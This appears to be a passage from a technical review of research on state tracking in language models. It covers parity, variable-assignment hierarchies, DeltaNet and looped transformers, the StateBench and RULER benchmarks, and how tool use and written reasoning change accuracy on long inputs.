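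Rearranging five objects arbitrarily can take four swaps, but DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token in each layer. On arbitrary rearrangements, every network's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. When given four tokens for each rearrangement, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range did very well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

### Rounding can produce an alternating state

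The argument against positive multipliers assumes exact multiplication, but real networks round their results. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* showed that rounding can make the state alternate even when no eigenvalue is negative. In one example, the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and every product is rounded to two decimal places. Each 1 in the input changes the state to

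(0.36p + 0.48q, 0.48p + 0.64q).

The eigenvalues of this update are 0 and 1. If the state is (0.12, 0.15), the products for the first number are 0.0432 and 0.072, which round to 0.04 and 0.07, for a sum of 0.11. The second number becomes 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. Updating (0.11, 0.16) gives (0.12, 0.15) again, so the state alternates with each 1. Without rounding, the first update would give (0.1152, 0.1536), and later updates would not change it.

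The published example covers strings that contain only ones. It extends to ordinary bit strings if DeltaNet sets β to 0 at each zero, which leaves the state unchanged. But the two states differ by only 0.01 in each number, and the cycle depends on the rounding rule. The example proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show whether training finds them.

Besides rounding, the number format can also determine whether a network can compute parity. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) studied networks that, like Mamba, multiply each stored number separately by a factor that is never negative. Parity requires a counter that wraps around at an even number. These networks can keep such a counter with unsigned integers but not with floating-point numbers, the usual format for neural networks. So a proof that an architecture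 can or cannot compute parity applies only to the kind of arithmetic it assumes.

More general linear networks can track some repeating patterns even with exact arithmetic. The product of two matrices with only positive eigenvalues can be a rotation, so a network can count repetitions of a two-symbol pattern, such as 10, even though neither symbol's matrix reverses or rotates the state by itself.

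### Four levels of variable assignment

Parity needs a state that can alternate, but many programs need less than that, and some need more. The four kinds of update in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* form a hierarchy:

| Level | Example | What affects the final value | Tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | The only assignment to x | Looking up a constant |
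| Overwrite by value | x = 4, later x = 2 | The last assignment to x | Tracking objects that the text names each time they move |
| Update from the variable's own value | x = x + 3 | Every update since x last received a constant | Parity, coin flips |
| Swap variables | x, y = y, x | Updates to other variables as well | Tracking the order of five or more items |

The formal definitions rely on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, as Liu and colleagues' proof did. The first level, write-once, needs only flags that can be set but never cleared. The second adds memory cells that can be overwritten, and the third adds counters that wrap around. The fourth allows every other finite-state system, including those that cannot be built from cells and counters.

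Swapping fewer than five variables is easier than the table suggests. If a program swaps only two variables, the final value of x depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, so the task is parity. Cells and counters are still enough for three or four variables, but rearranging five or more requires something beyond the third level. StateBench, the paper's benchmark, includes programs with 2, 4, 8 and 16 variables, so some of its swap programs belong to the third level by the formal definition.

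A plain copy such as x = y can also make a program harder than it looks. With a spare variable, three copies make a swap:

temp = x; x = y; y = temp

StateBench writes its swaps by copying and overwriting variables, with one spare variable. Programs that copy and overwrite can therefore reach the top level if they have at least six variables, five for the values and one spare. Some of Anil and colleagues' diverse programs, which had four to ten variables, were large enough. Their chain-like programs had two or three variables, too few for five-way swaps.

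By contrast, the box stories of Tang and colleagues belong mostly to the second level, because each instruction names an object and so overwrites that object's location.

LEGO is harder to place in this hierarchy because it assigns each variable only once, like the first level, but the negations along its chain make it a parity problem, like the third. The hierarchy also assumes a fixed number of variables, whereas a LEGO chain grows by adding new ones. Two experiments on "variable assignment" can test very different abilities, so a result from one may be weak evidence about the other.

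### Which levels an architecture can handle

According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, what a transformer can represent depends heavily on its numerical precision. If every number has a fixed number of bits, a standard transformer can generally solve only write-once problems at every input length, although some ways of rounding and adding allow a little more. With higher precision inside attention, it can also solve some, but not all, overwriting problems. An idealized transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve every problem up to the third level of the paper's hierarchy, and none beyond it if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes.

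TC⁰ covers threshold circuits of fixed depth, while NC¹ covers circuits with simpler gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

In September 2026, He and colleagues still had to assume that no such circuits exist. AI systems produced many results in complexity theory that autumn, but this question seems to have remained open. None of the theoretical computer science titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list compiled on October 7, indicates a solution. Lance Fortnow wrote on November 24 in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that a new proof about algebraic circuits gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

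Gated DeltaNet adds a multiplier between 0 and 1 to DeltaNet, which lets it shrink its entire stored state. With eigenvalues from −1 to 1, it can represent solutions at all four levels with fixed precision. With eigenvalues from 0 to 1, it can handle all overwriting problems and, because of rounding, at least some problems at the third level, though how many is unknown.

### What networks learn at each level

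*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested what the architectures learn in practice. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters from random weights on programs of 8 to 256 assignments, using the amount of data a standard rule recommends for pretraining a model of that size. They then tested the networks on programs of up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest in training. The hybrids combine attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers.

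| Network | First three levels | Swap programs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Fail to generalize fully to longer programs | Not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | Perfect at all lengths | Learned, but accuracy falls just beyond 256 assignments |
| Gated DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | Perfect at all lengths | Learned, and accurate up to about ten times the training length |
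| Hybrid, 0 to 1 | Nearly perfect at all lengths | Shorter range than the other hybrid |
| Hybrid, −1 to 1 | Nearly perfect at all lengths | Longer range than the other hybrid |

In the write-once programs at StateBench's first level, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value, so any line that mentions the variable gives the answer. The transformers' failure at this level therefore can't come from difficulty in updating a state. Transformers without position information lost accuracy as soon as programs exceeded the training range. Those with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing the distance between tokens, stayed accurate up to about ten times that length. The longer text itself must cause at least part of the problem, as in the scratchpad experiments where attention picked out the wrong part of a longer string.

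Gated DeltaNet with positive eigenvalues succeeded at the third level, which surprised the researchers and led them to study rounding. The way StateBench is constructed may also explain this success. Because the third-level programs imitate swaps, the amount added to a variable can be enough to determine its new value. If the source program repeatedly swaps 4 and 2, the third-level version always adds 8 to get from 4 to 2 and adds 2 to get back (modulo 10). Once this pattern has appeared, a network can set x to 2 after "x = x + 8" and to 4 after "x = x + 2" without using its previous value. Each update then works like an overwrite, which a network with positive eigenvalues can handle.

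The clue becomes less reliable with more variables, because different pairs of values can have the same difference. The experiment does not show whether the networks used the clue, rounding or something else. Updates of random size would remove the clue. Until someone tests this, Grazzi and colleagues' parity experiment is the better evidence on positive eigenvalues. In that experiment, the networks with positive eigenvalues did no better than guessing.

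A suitable architecture isn't enough either. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range can represent a solution to swap programs that works at every length, but the trained network was reliable only up to about 2,500 assignments. Among networks that could learn swap programs at all, accuracy was lower on programs with higher sensitivity, which is the share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final state. Median sensitivity was 8% at the first two levels and about 75% at the other two. Ordering the training programs from least to most sensitive made almost no difference to most of the networks. It helped only the transformers with rotary encoding, and only slightly.

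### Looped transformers

A transformer can also get more rounds of computation by running the same layers repeatedly. In a *looped transformer*, the number of repetitions can vary with the input, so a longer problem can get more. ALBERT also reuses its weights, but it always runs 12 layers.

In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, into a looped transformer. The first eight layers read the input once, the middle eight form the loop, and the last eight produce an answer from the loop's output. Each pass through the loop receives the processed input and the output of the previous pass. For a problem with 512 moves, the model runs the loop 512 times without writing any intermediate text.

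Wang and colleagues identify two reasons why more passes do not automatically help. First, training usually checks only the final answer, so the network gets no signal about how much of the computation to do in each pass. Requiring the final answer after every pass makes this worse, because an early pass can give it only by guessing or using a shortcut. The second reason is *state drift*, in which the numbers carried from one pass to the next can change in overall size, so that after hundreds of passes the loop receives inputs unlike any it had in training.

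Their method, Progress-Aligned Recurrence (PAR), addresses both problems. It trains pass k to give the correct state after the first k moves, and it rescales the numbers after each pass to the size they had after the first. To test whether both parts are necessary, Wang and colleagues trained networks on up to 16 rearrangements of items in five boxes and then asked for the contents of one box after 256 rearrangements. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

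| Training target | Rescaling | Accuracy at 256 moves, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer at every pass | Yes | 21%, 21% |
| Final answer at the last pass only | Yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| State after k moves at pass k | No | 20% |
| State after k moves at pass k | Yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |

A harder test counted an answer as correct only if all five boxes were right. After training on up to 32 swaps, PAR averaged 95.5% on sequences of 512 swaps over six runs, compared with 55.7% for RLT, an earlier looped transformer. The same base model with a scratchpad that recorded the full state after every swap was perfect at 32 swaps but fell to 35.6% at 64 and to chance (0.8%) at 512. The comparison did not include scratchpads with index labels or matched positions, which might have done better.

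A looped transformer also has to stop at the right time. At 512 moves, PAR's accuracy dropped to almost zero if the loop ran for a few extra passes. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained the network to output a signal for whether it had finished. A single signal was unreliable, so they took the answer from the first pass that signaled "finished" and began a run of eight passes in which at least six did. With this rule, accuracy at 512 moves was 92.9%, compared with 93.2% when the researchers supplied the correct number of passes.

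Training PAR normally requires the correct state after every move, much as scratchpad training does. Wang and colleagues also developed a version that learns from final answers alone. The first ten moves of a longer problem are a complete problem, so the network's answer to that shorter problem can serve as the target for pass 10. The best set-up scored 85% on 256-move problems after training on problems of up to 16 moves. Even in this version, the researchers decided that each pass should perform one move.

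PAR is less dependable in larger models. With Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the best run at each size reached 100% accuracy at 256 moves, but average accuracy over three runs was 72%, 58% and 81%. PAR also did poorly at deciding whether two points in a network are connected. That problem has no fixed sequence of steps to assign to the passes, because a solver can explore many paths at once.

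### Separating the architecture from the training data

A network may fail on long strings because the training data allowed a shortcut or because the architecture ruled out the intended algorithm. The two versions of Mamba trained on the same parity task, and only the one with negative multipliers learned it. With exact multiplication, the original version would fail on long enough strings whatever its training data, so its failure is not evidence about which procedures the data favor.

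Training a second architecture on the same examples can help show whether a network's failure to learn parity comes from the examples or from its architecture. If an LSTM learns parity from them and also gets longer strings right, the examples contain enough information for a network that already updates a state step by step. They may still be insufficient for a transformer, which can fit them by counting ones.

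A network's earlier training can also affect how well it generalizes. Wang and colleagues tested this with moves that each rotated the positions of three of five items. When training started from the ordinary pretrained model, PAR generalized from 16 moves to 256 in both runs. They then started from a copy that had already learned to solve up to 16 moves in a single pass. This network kept its one-pass solution, and its accuracy collapsed at about 1.4 times the training length, although the architecture could support a much more general procedure.

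## How current language models perform

Researchers trained most of the networks in the earlier experiments specifically on parity or variable assignment. Commercial language models learned from a very large body of general text, including explanations of parity and many programs, so they can probably already describe the correct procedure. Tests of these models mainly measure how reliably they carry it out, and the results depend heavily on what a model is allowed to do before it answers.

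| Setting | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Gives the answer with no working | What the network can compute in a forward pass |
| Written reasoning | Writes as much text as it likes, up to a limit, and then answers | Whether it chooses a correct procedure and follows it to the end without a slip |
| Code | Writes a program, which a computer runs | Whether it recognizes the problem, writes a correct program and gives it the right input |

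### Parity without written reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues, who compared seven theories using small transformers, also tested five existing models on most of their tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest, GPT-5.4 mini, dates from March 2026. GPT-4o mini has no reasoning mode, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the other four. Each parity prompt defined parity in plain English, then gave three solved 12-bit examples and the test string. The test strings had 8 to 128 bits, with 128 strings at each length.

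None of the models solved parity at 128 bits. Solving it required 95% accuracy, or 122 of the 128 strings, so a model could do much better than guessing and still fail. This standard was as strict as the one for the small transformers.

The small transformers also failed at parity, but on several other tasks the two groups had opposite results.

| Task | Small transformers trained on the task | Existing models without reasoning |
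|---|---|---|
| Parity | Failed, even on 8 bits | Failed at 128 bits |
| Are at least half the bits ones? | Solved | Failed at 128 bits, with some success on short strings |
| Which symbol is at a given position? | Solved | Failed at 128 symbols, with some success on short lists |
| Does a graph contain a given edge? | Failed | Solved |

A small transformer had up to 65,536 examples of the task it was tested on, while an existing model had three examples and its general training. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory of the architecture alone cannot predict what language models can do, because their training data, how they split text into tokens, and their later training also matter.

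Models' failure to look up a position may be related to their failure at parity. A model that cannot find the 90th symbol in a list will also have trouble finding the 90th bit of a string. Finding the right bit was also the main obstacle in the scratchpad experiments, although a model that writes its steps can search for the next bit instead of a numbered position.

When the researchers gave GPT-5 the same prompts with medium reasoning effort, it solved most of the tasks, including parity, at every length up to 128. The exceptions were matching brackets, adding binary numbers and one task that combines three lookups. Because the weights and prompts were the same in both tests, GPT-5's failure without written reasoning can't have come from misunderstanding the question.

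If GPT-5 updated a running parity one bit at a time with a constant error rate, 95% accuracy at 128 bits would require fewer than one mistake per 2,400 bits.

### Parity on strings of up to 500 bits

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on much longer strings. DeepSeek made these models by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The distilled models date from January 2025, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but comparing them shows how accuracy changes with string length and model size.

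The researchers tested 100 random strings at each of 12 lengths from 2 to 500 bits. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. If a model had not finished after 75,000 tokens, its answer counted as wrong. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's accuracy at length n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν).

Here p₀ is the accuracy for a string of length zero, p∞ is the level that accuracy approaches on very long strings, and ν is the *decay scale*. Each time the string gets ν bits longer, the gap between the accuracy and p∞ shrinks to about 37% of its previous size. If two models have the same p₀ and the same p∞, the one with the larger ν stays accurate on longer strings.

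Laber and colleagues fitted the curve in two ways, once with the same limit p∞ for all five models and once with a separate limit for each. In their most detailed example, adding lists of numbers, the shared limit worked better, and ν rose steadily from 26 for the smallest model to 363 for the largest. For parity, separate limits predicted results held out of the fit much better. The estimates of ν for parity below are for the sampling temperature (the degree of randomness in choosing tokens) that DeepSeek recommends.

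| Parameters | ν with separate limits | ν with a shared limit | Error rate per bit if p₀ = 100% and p∞ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25 | 30 | 2.0% |
| 7 billion | 81 | 97 | 0.6% |
| 14 billion | 57 | 292 | 0.9% |
| 32 billion | 42 | 369 | 1.2% |
| 70 billion | 103 | 366 | 0.5% |

The last column is a calculation from the separate-limit estimates, and it holds only under the two conditions in its heading.

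Laber and colleagues conclude that capability grows more slowly than model size. They describe ν as proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power. This power is about 0.69 with a shared limit, so doubling the parameters multiplies ν by 1.61. With separate limits the power is about 0.25, and doubling multiplies ν by 1.19.

For parity, even the smaller increase is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the power runs from −0.07 to 0.57, which includes no growth. The largest model has 47 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about four times its decay scale, and the 7-billion-parameter model did better than the next two larger models. The largest model is also the only one built on Llama, so its advantage could come partly from a different starting model.

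### Does a constant error rate explain the decline?

With a constant error rate e per bit, the accuracy of a running parity is

p(n) = ½ + ½ (1 − 2e)ⁿ.

This is the fitted curve with p₀ = 1, p∞ = ½ and ν = −1/ln(1 − 2e), which is close to 1/(2e) when e is small. We would therefore expect an exponential decline from a model that follows the intended algorithm and slips at a constant rate. For the largest model, a ν of 103 would correspond to about one slip in 200 bits.

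However, Laber and colleagues did not fix p∞ at ½. Random slips alone can't push accuracy below 50%, because a model that has lost track of the parity still guesses right half the time. Lower accuracy must have another cause, such as missing answers. On their bracket-matching task, the larger models leveled off near 50%, while the smaller ones approached zero because they often gave no answer. Using separate limits for the models also fitted the parity results better, which suggests that the models differed in a similar way there. If so, ν partly measures the length at which a model stops finishing its answers, and the error rates in the table are unreliable for the models that did this.

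The decay scale ν also depends on the choice of limit, so it can't be interpreted without that limit. For the largest model, the same results can yield a ν of either 103 or 366. Suppose one curve falls from 100% towards 50% with ν = 103 and another falls from 100% towards 0% with ν = 366. At 250 bits they are at 54% and 51%, a difference that would be hard to detect with 100 test strings. At 500 bits they are at 50% and 26%.

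A cleaner test would count unfinished answers separately. If accuracy among the finished answers fell faster than a constant error rate per step predicts, the model would be making more errors per step on longer strings, as models did in some of the scratchpad experiments.

On inputs of about 118 bits, correct responses averaged from roughly 1,400 tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model to 8,300 for the smallest. Listing only the running parities would take one token per bit, so the models wrote 12 to 70 times as much as the procedure requires.

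But doubling the length of the string made correct responses only 37% to 62% longer, whereas a list of running parities would double in length. Laber and colleagues suggest that models may do several operations without writing them down. Lucky guesses could also contribute to the smaller increase. When accuracy is near 50%, many correct answers come from responses in which the model lost track of the parity or skipped part of the string, and skipping is likely to make a response shorter.

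### Open models on StateBench

The most detailed results for variable assignment come from StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. The paper reports results for networks trained on the benchmark and for existing language models that had no training on it. The existing models performed as follows at the four levels of difficulty.

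| Level | Open 7-billion-parameter models | Four commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | Accurate | Accurate |
| Overwrite by value | About 90%, and lower on long programs | Accurate |
| Update from the variable's own value | Not reliably solved | Fall to chance on long programs |
| Swap variables | At chance at every length | Fall to chance on long programs |

The two open models were Olmo-3, a transformer, and Olmo-3-Hybrid, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both were tested on the multiple-choice form, where random guessing would score 20%. In this form, the model answers immediately, without writing out the intermediate states.

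The models were first trained on texts of up to about 8,000 tokens and later on texts of up to about 64,000, and the tests went up to 128,000. On overwriting programs, accuracy declined within the first 8,000 tokens and dropped noticeably after that. Among the smaller models tested, which had the same training data, a transformer with 275 million parameters fell to chance even on write-once programs longer than 8,000 tokens.

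The hybrid model's failure on swaps is the most informative of these results. Its Gated DeltaNet layers use the wider range of eigenvalues, which is enough for swap programs of any length, and much smaller hybrids learned such programs when trained on them directly. Training on general text apparently did not teach the 7-billion-parameter model a solution that works without written steps.

### Commercial models on long programs

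The commercial models were Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. They had to produce the final state instead of choosing it from a list, so the chance of guessing it was close to zero. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens contain roughly 700 to 4,000 assignments, and more in the compact formats. This estimate is based on the longest swap programs in StateBench, which have 64,000 assignments and take up to about 940,000 tokens, or 15 tokens per assignment. A model that gets 99.9% of its updates right would complete 4,000 of them without an error only 2% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 38,000 updates.

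A later line can remove an earlier error by overwriting the variable, but StateBench has few such lines. Each source program contains at most 64 plain overwrites, regardless of length, so nearly all the lines in a long swap program are parts of swaps. At the second level, by contrast, only the last assignment to each variable matters. A model can find those lines and ignore thousands of others, so a high score there shows that it can search a long text but doesn't show that it can update a state thousands of times.

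The fall to chance could therefore come from a model that follows the correct procedure with occasional errors, or from one that stops following it when the program gets long. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the paper doesn't state how much reasoning effort the models used, how much text they could write or whether they had access to tools. Recording one new value after each of 4,000 assignments would take about 20,000 tokens at five tokens per record, and a low output limit could make that impossible.

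Researchers could separate these explanations by finding the first wrong state in the written reasoning and by reporting how many responses ended before the model had processed the whole program. If accuracy starts to fall at the output limit, the drop would reflect the test's settings more than the model's ability to track state.

The researchers also did not test the strongest models available in December 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Stronger models would probably make fewer slips, so their scores would start to fall on longer programs. But any constant rate of slips would still lower scores once programs were long enough.

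### How the wording changes the score

StateBench's six text formats express the same assignments, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the wording. Four of the six look like this:

| Format | Setting a value | Copying a value |
|---|---|---|
| Integer code | a <- 38; | TMP <- b; |
| Spreadsheet | Enter 38 in cell A1. | Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell. |
| People in rooms | Alice enters the canteen. | Taylor moves to Bob's current location. |
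| Magic numbers | One of the special magic numbers for golden is: 3017169. | The special magic number for temporary becomes the number currently assigned to silver. |

The magic-number format imitates RULER, a benchmark for long texts, and places the assignments among lines of unrelated prose. The open models did much better on it than on the spreadsheet format. On write-once programs, small models were almost perfect with magic numbers but close to chance with spreadsheet cells. The 7-billion-parameter models also stayed accurate on longer programs in the magic-number format.

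The magic-number prompts may be easier, despite their unrelated prose, because their names and values are easier to tell apart. Each variable is a distinct English word and each value a seven-digit number, while the cells A1, B1 and C1 differ by a single letter. The models may also have seen more training text that resembles the magic-number prompts. StateBench does not test either explanation.

The paper reports each open model's best result among the six formats, so the figure of about 90% on overwriting reflects a favorable format. A user who writes the same program as spreadsheet instructions should expect lower accuracy. The result for swaps is more robust, because the models were at chance even in their best format.

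Format could affect the parity results too. Altabaa and colleagues put spaces between the bits, whereas the example prompt in Laber and colleagues' paper runs them together, as in 1010110. Some models combine several neighboring digits into one token, so they can't process the bits one token at a time and must have learned which bits each token contains. Neither paper tested the same model with both formats, so the size of this effect on their results is unknown.

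### Variable tracking in RULER

Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues introduced the RULER benchmark in 2024 to test how well models use long inputs. RULER includes a task called variable tracking, and developers often report RULER scores for new models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark to compare an Italian model with 15 others and gives an example of the variable tracking task.

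The example contains five assignments scattered among many repetitions of filler sentences such as "The grass is green". The first assignment sets VYI to 71476, and each of the others copies the previous variable, so SJZ copies VYI, OFG copies SJZ, LHF copies OFG and EVV copies LHF. The model must list every variable with the value 71476, and the correct answer is all five.

This is much easier than the harder levels of StateBench. No variable changes its value, so there are no outdated values to ignore, and the chain stays at four links as the text gets longer, because the added text is filler. A model can also answer correctly without following the links, by listing every variable name in the text, since all five variables belong to the same chain. A second chain with a different starting value would remove this shortcut.

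A good RULER score is also only indirect evidence that a model can do even this task. Sassella and colleagues tested inputs of about 4,000, 16,000 and 33,000 tokens and combined the results at each length into one score. Each score includes tasks in which the model only has to find a fact hidden in the text. When an input was too long for a model, they shortened it to fit, so the model could still succeed if the relevant facts were in the part that remained.

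### Running a program

In Python, one line computes the parity of a string:

print("10110".count("1") % 2)

The string contains three ones, and dividing 3 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so the line prints 1. A model that can run this line only has to recognize that code would help, write the line and copy the string into it. It no longer has to keep track of a state.

The model can still change a bit while copying the string, which makes the program return the wrong parity, and a second changed bit makes it right again. If the error rate per copied bit is constant, accuracy therefore declines along the same curve as with mistakes in a running parity. The rate may be much lower, since copying a bit requires no calculation. If the program can read the string from a file, the model doesn't have to copy it, and its accuracy no longer depends on the length.

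StateBench's variable assignment problems in integer code need only small changes in notation before a computer can run them. For the story about people moving between rooms, the model must first translate each sentence into an assignment. If there are thousands of sentences, the model would do better to write a short program that translates them all than to translate them one by one.

Success in this setting depends partly on a general ability to call functions, which other benchmarks measure directly. Sassella and colleagues also used one of these, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model chooses the right function, supplies the correct inputs and refrains from calling a function when none is suitable. A model could score well on such a benchmark and poorly on parity when it has no tools.

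Neither Altabaa and colleagues nor Laber and colleagues report letting the models run code, and the StateBench paper does not specify whether its models could. These results are therefore not evidence that a system with a code interpreter would fail on long inputs. One line of code can compute parity correctly for any input length, so such a system's remaining errors on parity would come from deciding when to use the code and what input to give it.

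## What the results show about general reasoning

A language model's accuracy on parity matters little in practice, since one line of code computes parity exactly. The results matter more widely only if they also apply to tasks that a short program can't solve.

### Why state tracking might matter widely

Many ordinary tasks require keeping track of a state, and Li and colleagues list reasoning about code, playing games, navigating an environment, and working out what the speakers in a conversation both take for granted. A chess player who receives only a list of moves must work out where the pieces stand before choosing a legal move. Li and colleagues add that language models fine-tuned on a related task sometimes reuse internal components. A mechanism for tracking rearrangements might therefore also help a model follow code or a game.

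*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers more direct evidence about code. The researchers analyzed CruxEval, a collection of Python functions, each with an input and the correct output. They traced the path each function takes on its input, wrote out every pass through a loop as separate steps, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the output. The results had two peaks, one for functions where almost no step mattered and one for functions where almost every step did. The researchers conclude that updates like those in parity are important for understanding real code.

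But a program with high sensitivity need not resemble parity. Take a loop that builds a copy of a text in capital letters:

out = ""
for c in text: out = out + c.upper()

Changing "out" at any step changes the result, so the sensitivity is 100%. But each output character depends on only one input character, so a transformer can write the copy by looking up one character at a time. The theorem that links high sensitivity to parity-like updates covers tasks with a fixed, finite set of states, whereas Python's strings and lists can grow. The CruxEval analysis is good evidence that a wrong intermediate value often makes the output of real code wrong, but weaker evidence that real code often needs the hardest kinds of update.

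### Turning other problems into rearrangements

The broadest argument for these tasks comes from a theorem David Barrington published in 1986. Li and colleagues explain that the theorem can be used to convert many problems into tracking rearrangements of five objects. These problems include simulating any machine with a finite number of states and evaluating formulas made of "and", "or" and "not".

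To see how this works for "x and y", put five objects in a row and choose two rearrangements, P and Q. Then make four moves:

1. If x is true, apply P.
2. If y is true, apply Q.
3. If x is true, undo P.
4. If y is true, undo Q.

If x is false, only the second and fourth moves happen, and they cancel. If y is false, only the first and third happen, and they cancel too. If both are true, the order of the moves matters and the objects may end up in new places. For example, P could send the objects in places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, and Q could send them to places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The object in place 1 goes to 2, back to 1, to 5 and finally to 3. The other four objects also end up in new places, so the row is out of order exactly when "x and y" is true.

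The combined move shifts all five objects around a single loop, as P and Q do, so it can replace P or Q in a larger formula. With four objects or fewer, everything cancels after at most three levels of nesting, so five is the smallest number that works.

A network that could track five objects at every length could therefore evaluate any such formula, given the right translation. However, the translation can make a problem much longer. Each level of "and" multiplies the number of moves by four, so a formula that combines 1,024 variables in ten levels becomes a list of more than a million moves. A network that starts making errors after a thousand moves might still evaluate the original formula correctly.

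The theorem also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, over inputs of every length. Many everyday cases are far easier. If a story states an object's new location each time it moves, a model can tell where the object is from its last mention, without composing any rearrangements.

The theorem relates problems to one another and does not describe what happens inside a network. A network that can track rearrangements may use a different mechanism for stories or code, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same one. In the boxes task, at least one model seems to use a different method, because it gathered information about a box only when it reached the question.

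### Parity is an extreme case

No function of a bit string is more sensitive than parity, and much natural data probably involves far less sensitive functions. Changing one word of a movie review, for example, usually doesn't change whether the review is positive or negative. A network biased toward less sensitive functions could therefore do badly on parity and well on reviews.

Hahn and Rofin write that the brittleness they proved has no implications by itself for generalization on real data, where a preference for low sensitivity need not always help. Their theory suggests that transformers generalize well to the extent that real data has bounded sensitivity. The CruxEval results suggest that some code is too sensitive for transformers to generalize well on, at least when a model has to answer in one forward pass. Writing out the steps lowers the sensitivity of each one, so the same code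 may be much easier for a model that can use a scratchpad.

### The same model with and without code

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested how much tools change the result. Their task uses a hidden function that combines many terms with exclusive or. Each term is true if its switch bit is on and three particular bits out of twelve are all 1. The model receives the first several terms and 32 examples, and must identify which of the 220 possible sets of three bits the next term uses. For each example, the model first has to compute whether the number of true known terms is odd or even and remove that parity from the answer. This computation gets longer as the number of known terms grows.

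Two commercial models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, attempted the task with high reasoning effort.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The table leaves out four Sol requests with 255 known terms that ended in server errors.

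Koplow and colleagues describe the results without tools as a collapse in the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A low error rate on each term could produce a similar pattern. On average, half the known terms are switched on in each example, so across the 32 examples a model has to evaluate about 240 terms if it knows 15, and about 2,000 if it knows 127. If it makes one mistake in 500 evaluations and needs all of them to be right, it succeeds 62% of the time with 15 known terms and 2% with 127. Opus 4.8 scored 60% and 3%. The match is rough, because a model might not need all 32 examples and the first score comes from ten trials. But the calculation shows that accuracy can fall this far without any change in the model's method.

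In a follow-up experiment, two smaller Qwen3 models could not reliably carry out the steps of a working program they had written. The models first solved a step by writing and running code. The researchers then switched off code execution, left the program and its output in the text, and gave the models examples for the next step. Accuracy fell to 0.2% for one model and 0.4% for the other, about chance, and three rounds of revision did not help.

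### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers had already argued over the same distinction in 2025, after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

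The five models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt did not help on either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

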